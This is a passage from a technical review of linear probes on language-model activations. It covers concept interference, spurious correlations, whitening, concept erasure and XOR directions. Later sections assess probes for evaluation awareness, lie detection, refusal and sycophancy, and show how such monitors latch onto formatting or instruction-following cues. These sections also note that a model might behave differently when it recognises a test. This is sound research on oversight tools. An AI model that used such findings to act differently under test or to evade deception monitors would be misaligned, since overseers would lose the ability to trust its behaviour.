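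Lu and colleagues remove it by subtracting each cluster's average from the activations in that cluster, a step called cluster centring. In the example, this would recover the true overlaps of 0 and 0.6. They found the clusters by looking at plots of the activations, which leaves some room for choice. They name automatic detection as future work.

Lu and colleagues' first test used SCAN, an artificial task in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They trained small transformers on 4 to 80 per cent of the distinct commands and tested them on new ones. Higher interference was associated with more errors, but only weakly for individual commands. Among models with 12, 32 or 64 dimensions that saw 4 per cent of the commands, the correlation between the interference score and a correct answer was between −0.18 and −0.28, so the score accounted for at most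 about 8 per cent of the variation in correctness. They also checked command length and training-data statistics, and concluded that neither could explain the link.

The next test used two-step questions, such as "What year was the author of *1984* born?" The team kept only questions for which the model could answer both steps separately, and compared the activations for those steps. For Llama-3.2-3B, they grouped the questions into bins by interference score and found a correlation of −0.855 between the score and accuracy. This isn't comparable with the much weaker SCAN correlation, because averaging within bins removes most of the variation between individual questions. A correlation across bins can therefore be high even when the score predicts single answers poorly. OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B showed a similar relationship.

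For factual questions in other languages, Lu and colleagues compared the activation for the English version of a question with a set of directions for the target language. They estimated these directions from 1,200 passages in that language, keeping enough to cover 99 per cent of the variance. On Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, the resulting score beat a random ranking of the questions in every language tested, except Chinese on Qwen. They suggest that Qwen's bilingual training may let it represent facts directly in Chinese, without needing to combine an English fact with a language.

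The method doesn't need the combined input, but it does need some test results, because the team used a 10 per cent validation set to choose the layer.

The language model made all of these errors, not a probe. Lu and colleagues argue that the model's later layers read overlapping concepts imperfectly and so combine them badly. A probe has its own weights, and training may have adjusted them to correct for the overlap, so it can read both concepts even when the model gives a wrong answer. The model can also answer correctly when a linear probe fails, because its later layers can apply nonlinear steps that the probe lacks. The score could be a quick way to choose which pairs of concepts to test a probe on, but it can't replace the test.

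### Comparing probes trained separately

Another approach is to train probes for several concepts and compare the probes' directions. The result depends heavily on the negative examples. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six probes on OLMo-2 1B, one for each category of moral judgement in psychology's Moral Foundations Theory: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The negative example for each moral sentence was a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. For comparison, he trained six probes for unrelated concepts, such as tense and grammaticality, in two ways.

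| Concepts | Negative examples | Average cosine between probes |
|---|---|---|
| Six moral categories | Matched to each positive example | 0.26 |
| Six non-moral concepts | Matched to each positive example | 0.013 |
| Six non-moral concepts | One shared set of 40 neutral statements | 0.53 |

The contrast between 0.26 and 0.013 suggests that the moral probes have something in common, though it may not be morality. Moral statements also tend to be emotionally charged, and Reblitz-Richardson did not control for that.

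The 0.53 could come from shared negative examples, even if the concepts themselves don't overlap. Suppose the positive texts for two concepts have average activations d₁ and d₂, and the shared neutral texts have average activation u, where all three vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The difference-of-means probes are then d₁ − u and d₂ − u. Their dot product is 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is 0.5, entirely because both probes subtract u.

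In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 probes on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, each for a different kind of harm, such as weapons or employment scams. They compared ten harmful questions of each kind with ten safe prompts from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. In every layer except the second-to-last, one direction accounted for at least 95 per cent of the combined squared length of the 55 weight vectors. They took this as evidence that harmfulness occupies a very low-dimensional part of activation space.

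The shared baseline probably explains only part of this. If 55 directions of equal length all overlap equally, one direction can account for 95 per cent only when the overlap is about 0.95. The overlap of 0.53 in Reblitz-Richardson's shared-baseline test would give 54 per cent. Shah and colleagues also took all their harmful questions from one dataset, so each probe could partly learn to distinguish that dataset's style from Alpaca's.

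Two of their other results fit this explanation. When they ranked words by probe score, the weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their top ten words, including "the", "Halifax" and "Fairfield". Average accuracy also fell from 0.90 on held-out questions to 0.65 on harmful requests and maths problems from other datasets. A common harmfulness direction is still possible, but the near-parallel probes are weak evidence for it.

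The cosine between probes also depends on the training method. Using the difference of means instead of trained weights raised the average cosine between Reblitz-Richardson's moral probes from 0.22 to 0.41 at the model's first layer. In the two-concept model, fully correcting for overlap can reverse the cosine's sign. If two concept directions have a cosine of 0.6, their fully corrected probes have a cosine of −0.6, because each probe subtracts some of the other concept. To estimate the overlap between concepts from the cosine between their probes, we therefore need to know how the training handled each concept's presence in the other's data.

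Noise in the estimated directions tends to make overlap look smaller than it is. Reblitz-Richardson had 32 training pairs per category and counted a direction as stable if probes trained on resampled data had an average cosine above 0.8 with the original. If each estimated direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the true one and the errors are unrelated, a true overlap of 0.4 would measure about 0.26 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4).

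### Right angles by construction

Adjusting probe directions before comparing them can make the comparison meaningless. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, then applied Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which goes through the directions in order and removes from each any part that lies along the earlier ones. The largest absolute cosine afterwards was 0.069. They took this as confirmation that the four concepts are nearly at right angles in the model itself, and not because of the correction.

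Perpendicular directions after Gram–Schmidt don't show that the original directions were perpendicular, because the procedure produces right angles from almost any starting directions. For example, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) overlap by 0.6. Removing the part of d₂ that lies along d₁ leaves (0, 0.8), which is perpendicular to d₁. The same happens if the original overlap is 0.99. The result also depends on the order of the directions, since the procedure keeps the first one unchanged and alters only the later ones.

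The cosines before the correction and the accuracy of each probe after it would both be informative. A corrected probe that still works well must be detecting some part of its concept that the other directions don't contain.

### Testing a probe on all four combinations

The most direct way to test whether a second concept interferes with a probe is to run the probe on texts with and without that concept. This requires four groups of texts, or cells: neither concept, the target only, the second concept only, and both. The researcher uses the same threshold for all four and reports accuracy for each cell separately.

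The uncorrected probe from the two-concept model shows why the separate figures matter. In this example, the overlap is 0.6, the threshold is 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Text contains | Correct answer | Average score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither concept | No | 0 | 99.4% |
| Target only | Yes | 1 | 99.4% |
| Second concept only | No | 0.6 | 31% |
| Both | Yes | 1.6 | over 99.9% |

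Suppose that in an ordinary test set 49 per cent of texts contain neither concept, 49 per cent contain only the target, 1 per cent contain both, and 1 per cent contain only the second concept. Overall accuracy is then 98.7 per cent, although the probe is wrong on more than two thirds of the texts that contain only the second concept.

AUROC can also depend on which cells we compare. It is 0.9998 for target-only texts against texts containing neither concept, but 0.92 for target-only texts against texts containing only the second concept. If only the probe's threshold is wrong, AUROC stays high in both comparisons.

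The average scores give a clue to the cause. Writing s for the average score in a cell, we can calculate

interaction = (s_both − s_second only) − (s_target only − s_neither)

The interaction is the target's effect when the second concept is present minus its effect when the second concept is absent. In the table it is (1.6 − 0.6) − (1 − 0) = 0, because the second concept adds 0.6 whether or not the target is present. If the target raised the score by only 0.3 when the second concept was present, the interaction would be −0.7. That would suggest the model encodes the target differently in the two contexts, and a single threshold adjustment based on the second concept's average effect would not correct for it.

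Overlapping directions and correlated training data can both add a constant amount to the probe's score, so an interaction of 0 is consistent with either. A researcher can tell them apart by retraining the probe on equal numbers of texts from all four cells, which removes the correlation between the concepts but not the overlap between their directions. If the target is a conjunction of the two concepts, only the "both" cell is positive, and the accuracies in the two single-concept cells show whether the probe wrongly labels texts with only one concept as positive.

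The cells need a reasonable number of texts. With 100 texts in a cell and an accuracy of 90 per cent, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so a difference of a few points between cells could easily be chance. The texts should also be alike in other respects, which is the purpose of matched pairs. (Neuroscientists use a related test in which they train a decoder under one condition and test it under another.)

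Reblitz-Richardson ran part of this test. He applied the six moral probes to 300 short dilemmas in which two moral categories conflict, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. For every category, the probe scored the dilemma above a matched neutral sentence in more than 95 per cent of pairs. This shows that a second moral category doesn't usually hide the first. But the test only compares texts that involve both categories with texts that involve neither, so a care probe could pass by responding to the conflict over authority. To rule that out, we would need the care probe's scores on texts that involve authority but not care.

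Reblitz-Richardson also trained a new probe for each of the 15 pairs of categories. If a dilemma's activation were the sum of its two moral components, the new probe's direction would lie in the plane of the two original directions. On average, only 12 per cent of the new direction's squared length lay in that plane, compared with 4 per cent for planes of unrelated categories. He attributes the remainder to features of moral conflict or to the dilemmas' narrative style. Some of it is probably noise, because each new probe had only 16 training pairs.

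*Stop Probing, Start Coding* uses a stricter design that withholds one combination of concepts from training. With three concepts, the training data include the first with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. The paper argues that a linear probe can classify the training combinations perfectly and still fail on the new one. For example, in the two-concept model with an overlap of −0.6 and a threshold of 0.5, the uncorrected probe fails only on texts that contain both concepts. A threshold of 0.2 would classify all four combinations correctly, but a researcher who never saw texts with both concepts would have no reason to choose it.

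In that paper's synthetic experiments, a nonlinear method given the true concept directions recovered the concepts almost perfectly on new combinations, so the activations still contained the information.

The test can also use texts with different numbers of other concepts. For random directions, the estimate √(k/d) implies that the error in a probe's score doubles when the number of active concepts k quadruples. A researcher could check this by plotting accuracy against the number of added concepts. Costa and Tolooshams did something similar with their autoencoders by changing how many features could be active at once. When more features were active, pairs were active together more often, but the average product of their strengths fell, and net interference showed no consistent trend. They changed the autoencoders' settings rather than the texts, so their results don't show how well a probe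 would work on texts that contain more concepts. The results do suggest that a prediction could overestimate interference if it holds every concept's strength constant.

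## Concepts that occur together in the training data

A probe can confuse two concepts that often appear together in its training texts, even if their directions are perpendicular. Suppose the target concept A and a second concept B have perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂, each of length 1. Suppose also that half of the training texts contain A, and that B appears in 90 per cent of those texts and 10 per cent of the rest.

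The average activation is then d₁ + 0.9d₂ for texts with A and 0.1d₂ for texts without it. A difference-of-means probe therefore has the weights

w = d₁ + 0.8d₂

The overlap between the concepts is 0, but the probe responds to B almost as strongly as to A. Its midpoint threshold is 0.9. The table compares its error rates with those of a probe that uses only d₁ and a threshold of 0.5. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction.

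| Text contains | Share of training texts | Average score with w | Errors with w | Errors with d₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 0 | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| A only | 5% | 1.0 | 35% | 0.6% |
| B only | 5% | 0.8 | 35% | 0.6% |
| Both | 45% | 1.8 | 0.02% | 0.6% |

The difference-of-means probe is 96.5 per cent accurate on new texts from the same source, so an ordinary test would hardly reveal the problem. Its accuracy is only 65 per cent on texts that contain exactly one of the two concepts.

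The confusion is worse if B is the more prominent concept. If B moves the activation 1.5 times as far as A does, B alone scores 1.8 and A alone still scores 1.0. The midpoint threshold is now 1.4, so the probe typically flags texts with only B and misses texts with only A. On a test set of only these two kinds of text, AUROC falls below 0.5.

### Probing for a concept that isn't there

One might expect a probe to ignore B if A's own features already allow perfect accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a widest-margin probe will still use B under three assumptions:

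- The two concepts occupy separate entries of the activation, so their directions don't overlap.
- The target's features alone separate the positive texts from the negative ones.
- Among the texts closest to the boundary of a probe that uses only the target's features, the other concept's features also separate positive from negative.

The proof also centres the activations at zero. Four invented texts show why training for the widest margin can produce a probe that uses both the target and the other concept. The first entry of each activation represents the target, and the second represents the other concept. The positive texts are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negative texts are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the first entry and a probe that weights both entries equally each classify all four texts correctly. The nearest texts are 1 unit from the first probe's boundary,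 while every text is 1.41 units from the second's, so training for the widest margin selects the second probe. That probe can't classify a new positive text at (1, −1), because the text lies exactly on its boundary.

The same is true of logistic regression on separable classes after enough training. But the theorem shows only that the other concept's weight isn't zero, so the weight could be very small. Real activations are also unlikely to keep concepts in separate entries.

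Kumar and colleagues' experiments show that the effect can be large. In one, they generated sentences with or without number words such as "fifteen", and made some longer by adding the word "pad" ten times. They trained a small network on sentences of only one length to detect number words, so the task did not require it to represent length. Then they trained a probe for length on the network's activations.

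The probe's accuracy was about 50 per cent when length and number words were uncorrelated in its data, which supports the claim that length was absent from the activations. Accuracy rose with the correlation because the probe could use number words to guess the length. Probing for negation words in a language model trained to recognise contradictions gave the same pattern. In the 90/10 example, a probe could similarly reach 90 per cent accuracy for A by reading only B, even if the model didn't represent A.

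They also propose a *spuriousness score* to measure this reliance. It compares the accuracy of the probe with that of a clean probe on texts where the usual correlation fails. In the 90/10 example, these accuracies are 65 and 99.4 per cent, so the score is 1 − 65/99.4, or about 0.35. A score of 0 means the probe is as accurate as the clean one.

### What whitening repairs

A difference-of-means probe is especially vulnerable to a cue that varies a lot within each class and also differs slightly between the classes. Suppose the average activations of the two classes differ by 1 unit along the target's direction and by 1 unit along the direction for the text's formality. Within each class, activations have a standard deviation of 0.5 along the target's direction and 3 along the formality direction. The probe gives both directions a weight of 1, so formality causes most of the variation in its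 score, and AUROC is only 0.68.

Whitening rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction within the classes. Here it amounts to dividing each weight by the variance along its direction, which gives the target a weight of 4 and formality a weight of 0.11. AUROC rises to 0.92. Linear discriminant analysis applies the same covariance correction to overlapping concepts.

In the 90/10 example, whitening reduces B's weight from 0.8 to about 0.25 and the error rate on texts with only one concept from 35 to 3.4 per cent. The weight stays above 0 because B is useful evidence for A in the training data. The whitened probe misclassifies 0.45 per cent of texts from the training source, compared with 0.62 per cent for the probe that uses d₁ alone.

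Whitening can't separate concept A from concept B if B is present in every text with A and absent from every text without A. B then doesn't vary within either class, so whitening has no variation in B to discount. No other training method could separate the two concepts using only those texts and labels.

The online post *A necessity check for linear safety probes* (2026) uses whitening to check whether a probe has picked up a correlated cue. It covers refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in four families of language models. The first two tests examined whether each probe direction could detect the behaviour and steer the model. The third, called silencing, removed the activation's component along the direction at every token. If the model relies on that direction, silencing should make the behaviour less frequent.

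| Model and behaviour | Cosine between plain and whitened directions | Did removing the plain direction reduce the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, sycophancy | 1.00 | Yes |
| Llama-3, refusal | at least 0.92 | Yes |
| Gemma-2, refusal | 0.54 | No, refusals rose by 3 points |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 0.12 | No |

On Gemma-2, removing the whitened direction instead reduced refusals by 17 percentage points. The post recommends using the plain direction when the cosine is at least 0.80 and the whitened one otherwise, then testing whether removing the chosen direction suppresses the behaviour. Across 22 test cases, this procedure found a working direction in all 17 cases where one existed and raised an alarm in the other 5. But the author chose the 0.80 cut-off using the same data, and says the least certain claim is that it transfers to other behaviours. Later layers might also rebuild a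 removed signal, so the test would fail even though the model uses the direction.

The post reports a detection AUROC of at least 0.91 for every combination of model, behaviour and method, but its table lists 0.49 for the plain direction on Mistral-7B. If 0.49 is correct, that probe was already failing at detection before any attempt at silencing.

A low cosine can also occur when B overlaps with A but is equally common in both classes. The plain direction then contains no correlated cue, but whitening still tilts the direction away from d₂. At full correction, the cosine between the plain and whitened directions is √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.8 for an overlap of 0.6 and 0.44 for an overlap of 0.9. A low cosine therefore shows that within-class variation matters, but distinguishing correlation from overlap still requires texts with all four combinations of the concepts.

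### Detecting tests or detecting exam format?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model might behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained difference-of-means probes for evaluation awareness on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probe they selected had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier based on prompt length and 0.598 for one based on the number of special characters. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation, not just spurious correlations.

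These comparisons rule out only two simple cues. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and that maths questions from real users could get test-like scores.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated the formatting cue from the prompt's purpose by combining each format (benchmark or conversational) with each purpose (test or ordinary use). She took test questions from standard benchmarks and ordinary prompts from real users, and matched their lengths. She then had a language model rewrite user prompts in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue-reasoning test as conversational test prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts that logistic-regression probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as tests.

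| Training texts | Benchmark questions | Conversational test prompts | Ordinary user prompts | User prompts in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and ordinary user prompts | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four groups | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The first probe's output tracks the format in all four columns, so it is wrong whenever the format doesn't match the purpose. Rewriting user prompts in a formal academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the probe detects benchmark formatting, at least in this model.

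It is less clear that the second probe detects evaluation. Devbunova tested it on held-out prompts from the same four groups, so it could have learned to recognise the dialogue dataset by its style. AdvBench and HarmBench are benchmarks of harmful requests, and neither probe classified any of their prompts as tests. These prompts may contain little evidence that they come from a benchmark, but the result gives no sign that the second probe generalises. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the balanced training as recovering "a genuine context signal", which seems stronger than the evidence supports.

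### What lie detectors pick up

Probes for lying face a similar problem because true answers usually have other things in common. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) tested eight existing probes on language models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The paper counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says when acting as an ordinary assistant. This definition is debatable because a model playing a character arguably isn't lying, but users see the same false statement either way.

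In the first test, the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character, so the system prompt, which sets up the role, was enough to identify the correct label. In the second test, the team removed this cue by placing both the true and false answers after the character's system prompt.

They also built tests that reversed other correlations. In one, the model had to put its answer to a question such as "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The correct answer broke this instruction by using round brackets, and the wrong answer followed it. The table shows the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the existing probes and one new probe.

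| What the probe's training contrasted | Separate system prompts | Shared system prompt | Wrong answer follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest and deceptive answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest, before the same statements | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
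| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus instructions to answer falsely (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Two probes in the table were trained on data with different system prompts for honest and dishonest examples, and both dropped below chance when the system prompt was the same. The two trained without that cue barely changed. But all four failed the formatting test. An AUROC of 0.032 means that the probe ranked the wrong answer as more truthful in almost 97 per cent of pairings. We would expect this result if following instructions affected the score more than truth did.

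Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on data that include questions where the system prompt demands the false answer, so truth no longer correlates with obedience or with the answer the model is most likely to give. The probe's perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising because they designed the training data to break these correlations. The character test is more convincing, since the probe had not seen these characters in training.

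Other cues probably remain. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three tests with reversed correlations, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's system prompt.

Two further results suggest that surface cues affect other probes. *Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence in misalignment research, reports that existing deception probes have high false-positive rates on honest texts with deceptive-looking features, such as harmless sarcasm. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that removing text that gave away the behaviour, such as system prompts and written reasoning, lowered probe AUROC by 8 to 38 points. The filtering may also have removed legitimate evidence, so the drop doesn't show that the probes were using the wrong concept.

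These studies support Kumar and colleagues' warning that probes use whatever correlates with the label. They also give reason to be less pessimistic, because changing the training texts greatly reduced the failures the researchers tested for.

### Balancing and reweighting

The most direct remedy is to train on equal numbers of texts from all four combinations of A and B. The difference of means then equals d₁, though any overlap remains.

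Balancing can also discard a lot of data. In the 90/10 example, a set of 1,000 texts contains 450 with both concepts, 450 with neither, and 50 with each concept alone. Cutting every group to 50 leaves 200 texts. Balancing ten yes-or-no cues along with the target would require 2¹¹, or 2,048, groups. Many of them would probably be empty.

Writing new texts can supply combinations of concepts that the training data lacks, but the new texts may introduce other cues. Some of Devbunova's rewritten prompts accidentally included answers, which hid part of the formatting effect. The standard probe classified 55 to 70 per cent of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before she removed the answers, and 94 to 95 per cent afterwards.

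Matched pairs are an easier form of balancing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair presented the task as a test, for example by mentioning a benchmark, and the other presented it as ordinary use. Matching controls only the cues that the researcher thought of, and here the explicit mention of a test remains a cue. The probe might respond to words like "benchmark" and miss a test that the prompt doesn't identify as one.

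Reweighting keeps all the texts but counts the rare ones more heavily. In the 90/10 example, each text with only one concept counts nine times as much as a text with both or neither, and the weighted difference of means is again d₁. However, the estimate is noisier because it relies heavily on 100 texts. The 1,000 weighted texts give an estimate only about as precise as one from 360 equally weighted texts. Reweighting can't help if a group is empty.

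Reweighting the training texts may also fail with logistic regression. Activations have thousands of entries, so a straight boundary can often separate a thousand training texts perfectly. When it can, logistic regression with enough training and no penalty on large probe weights ends up at the boundary with the widest margin. That boundary depends on where the nearest texts lie, so changing how much each text counts doesn't move it.

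### When removing B also removes part of A

Another remedy is to erase B from the activations before training the probe for A. If the researcher knows B's direction, d₂, and it is perpendicular to A's direction, d₁, removing the component along d₂ leaves A intact. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the same step removes 36 per cent of the squared length of d₁.

Correlation causes damage even without overlap, because the researcher has to estimate B's direction from the same texts. In the 90/10 example, A appears in 90 per cent of the texts with B and in 10 per cent of those without it. The difference of means for B is therefore d₂ + 0.8d₁, and removing that direction takes away 39 per cent of A's squared length. Within the plane of d₁ and d₂, only one direction remains, along which the texts have these average positions:

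| Text contains | Position after removal |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| A only | 0.78 |
| B only | −0.62 |
| Both | 0.16 |

The average position is now 0.08 both for texts with B and for texts without it, so B no longer correlates with the activation in these data. But adding B to a text still moves its position by −0.62. Texts with both concepts and texts with neither, which together make up 90 per cent of the data, are now only 0.16 apart, compared with 1 along d₁, so A is much harder to read.

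Kumar and colleagues found severe damage of this kind with iterative nullspace projection, a method that repeatedly trains a probe for B and removes its direction. They started with classifiers that didn't use B, so a good removal method would not have affected them. But their accuracy at recognising contradictions dropped to chance at every level of correlation except zero. Stopping the removal early could also be harmful. In the number-word experiment, when length and number words agreed in 80 per cent of the texts, the classifier had become more sensitive to sentence length by the time its accuracy started to drop.

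A newer method, LEACE, removes the correlation with B in one step and changes the activations as little as possible. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, which also keeps the covariance between the activations and the label for A unchanged. The paper tests both methods by removing gender from the activations of a model that predicts from a biography whether someone is a professor. As the correlation between gender and profession in the training data increased, SPLICE gave better accuracy than LEACE, both overall and in the worst-affected group.

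SPLICE's advantage depends on whether and how the classifier is retrained after the erasure. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two methods erase the same directions, linear classifiers retrained without a penalty on large weights make identical predictions. The erased directions alone determine how much linear information about A is lost. SPLICE can therefore make A easier to find for a classifier that uses such a penalty or isn't retrained, but it can't restore the lost information.

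In a test without retraining, Holstege and colleagues measured how Llama models choose between "he" and "she" after a profession. They wanted to remove stereotypes, such as plumbers being male, and keep facts, such as a waitress being female. For Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase in a word's factual male score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. This factor was 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLICE, while both methods largely removed the effect of stereotypes. For Llama 3 8B, the factor fell from 19.0 to 7.7 with LEACE and to 13.4 with SPLICE. SPLICE therefore changed the model's behaviour even though it kept the covariance unchanged. They also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers, where researchers often place their probes.

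## Concepts encoded differently when another is present

A concept that never varied in the training texts can still make a probe less accurate on new texts. If the concept's direction only overlaps with the target's and the concept is present in every new text, a new threshold fixes the problem. The problem is worse when the concept changes how the model encodes the target, because the probe has learned only the direction that applied in training.

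### Reading "exactly one of the two"

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two concepts, A and B, is present. It is the simplest combination of the two that a linear probe can't read from separate directions for A and B.

Suppose a probe gives weight p to concept A and weight q to concept B, and flags texts that score above a threshold t. With both weights at 1, a threshold of 1.5 detects "A and B", and a threshold of 0.5 detects "A or B". To detect XOR (A or B, but not both), the probe must not flag a text with neither concept, which scores 0, so t can't be negative. It must flag texts with only A and texts with only B, so p and q must both exceed t. But then p + q also exceeds t, and the probe wrongly flags texts that contain both.

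The "A or B" probe still gets three of the four combinations right, which gives 75 per cent accuracy when all four are equally common. If a linear probe for XOR does clearly better than that, the activation must contain something beyond separate directions for A and B.

A linear probe can recover the XOR of two concepts even if the model doesn't compute XOR itself. For example, it would be useful for a language model to represent "hot dog" separately from "hot" and "dog". If it has a direction for each of the three, the score "hot" + "dog" − 2 × "hot dog" is 1 when exactly one of the two concepts is present and 0 when both or neither are, which is XOR.

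XOR is another way to describe an encoding that depends on context. Let u be the change that A makes to the activation when B is absent, and v the change when B is present. The average of u and v is the part of A's effect that is the same in both contexts. Half their difference is the part that changes sign when B appears, which is an XOR component.

### How much of the margin survives

To calculate the damage, we can write A and B as +1 when present and −1 when absent. XOR is then −A·B, which is +1 when exactly one of them is present. Suppose that the activation is

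h = A·d_A + B·d_B − s·A·B·d_X + noise

where the three directions have length 1 and are at right angles, and s is the strength of the XOR component relative to A.

If no training text contains B, then −A·B equals A, and A moves the activation along d_A + s·d_X. A difference-of-means probe learns exactly this direction. Its score, leaving out the noise, is A(1 + s²) when B is absent and A(1 − s²) when B is present. The margin, meaning the average distance from the threshold of 0, therefore shrinks to a fraction

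(1 − s²) / (1 + s²)

of its value in training. The table gives the resulting error rates when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 in every direction.

| Strength of XOR, s | Margin kept when B appears | Errors without B | Errors with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.07% | 24% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.02% | 50% |

A stronger XOR component makes the probe look better on texts like its training texts but makes it worse on the others. If s is greater than 1, the margin becomes negative, and among texts with B, the probe scores those with A below those without it. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because the two groups' scores move toward each other as the XOR component grows.

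If u and v have the same length, the fraction of the margin that remains is also the cosine of the angle between them. Noël found a cosine of 0.37 between probes for test awareness built from different wordings. If context-dependent encoding were the only reason this cosine is below 1, a probe trained on one wording would keep 37 per cent of its margin on the other, which corresponds to an s of about 0.68.

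Training on equal numbers of texts with and without B solves the problem in this model. The XOR contributions cancel in the difference of means, so the probe's weights become d_A and its error rate is 0.6 per cent whether or not B is present. But researchers can only balance the training texts for concepts they think to vary, and B may not be one of them.

### An argument that probes should never transfer

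Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, drew attention to this problem in 2024. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, summarises his claim as being that XOR directions will cause linear probes to fail to generalise. The argument runs as follows:

1. Whenever a linear probe can read two concepts from a model's activations, it can also read their XOR, even if the model has no obvious use for it.
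2. If B is absent from all the training texts, A and the XOR of A and B have identical labels, so the training data can't distinguish them.
3. If their directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the probe gives them equal weight.
4. When B is present, the XOR reverses and cancels A, so accuracy falls to 50 per cent.
5. Any new collection of texts differs from the training texts in some concept. (Film reviews and product reviews differ in subject, for example.) Probes should therefore fail on every new collection.

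The conclusion is wrong, because probes often work reasonably well on new kinds of text and get worse gradually as the texts become less like the training data. At least one premise must therefore be too strong. It is probably the third, because under the margin formula, accuracy falls to chance only if XOR is as strong as the target.

Weaker XORs can also explain the gradual decline. Suppose that 16 concepts are constant in training and that each forms an XOR of strength 0.25 with the target. The probe keeps 94 per cent of its margin if one of these concepts changes, half if eight change, and none if all 16 change. Each XOR has little effect by itself, but a text that differs from the training data in many ways could still make the probe fail.

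The first premise is also surprising, because the number of combinations grows so quickly. Twenty concepts form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of two or more. Using a model's limited number of dimensions to encode combinations would seem wasteful.

### Alice, Bob and "not"

Marks tested the first premise on LLaMA-2-13B. He took about 1,500 statements such as "The city of Oslo is in Norway" and a similar number containing "not"; both sets included true and false statements. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, then trained linear probes on the layer 14 activations at the final full stop.

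A probe for the XOR of "the speaker is Alice" and "the statement contains 'not'", which has no obvious use, was perfect or nearly perfect on held-out statements. Its accuracy was well above the 75 per cent possible if the two features were encoded only along separate directions. Marks then subtracted the average activation of each group, negated and non-negated, from the statements in that group. Probes could no longer read negation, but they could still read the XOR. He got similar results with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

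As a control, Marks shuffled the entries within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroyed what the model had learned but kept the weights' overall statistics. Probes could still detect the speaker and the negation, but the XOR probe's accuracy no longer exceeded 75 per cent. This suggests that XOR doesn't arise merely from passing two concepts through a large network.

He then tested whether XOR harmed generalization as the argument predicts. A probe for truth trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but one trained on statements without "not" transferred much less well to statements with it. So the presence of an XOR direction doesn't predict failure well unless its strength is also measured. In the Alice and Bob data, negation lay along the direction of greatest variation and the speaker along the third greatest, while their XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards.

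The evidence for XORs of *arbitrary* concepts is weaker than these results might suggest. One attempt to repeat the test on a different model used the speaker and the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes reached over 90 per cent accuracy for each concept but at most 75 per cent for their XOR, and a probe for "A or B" could do about as well. Another test, on the much smaller Pythia-70M, found XOR accuracy above 75 per cent only in the last layer, at training step 16,000.

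### Why XOR might be readable but weak

One explanation proposed in response to Marks is that XORs are a side effect of interference between the model's computations of A and B, rather than something the model computes for a purpose. Suppose some attention heads help detect both concepts. Each head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute, so it contributes less to detecting A when some of its attention goes to B. The activation for A then differs slightly but systematically depending on B. With several thousand dimensions, a linear probe may need only a small systematic difference to read XOR well.

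Newgas shows how this can happen in a toy network, which he trained to detect every pair among 100 concepts, with three active at a time. The neurons' weights for each concept mostly took one of two values, so there were four kinds of neuron for any two concepts. Their outputs are as follows, ignoring the other concepts and using typical weights of 0.1 and −0.25, a constant of 0.05 and a ReLU.

| Weights on A and B | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
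|---|---|---|---|---|
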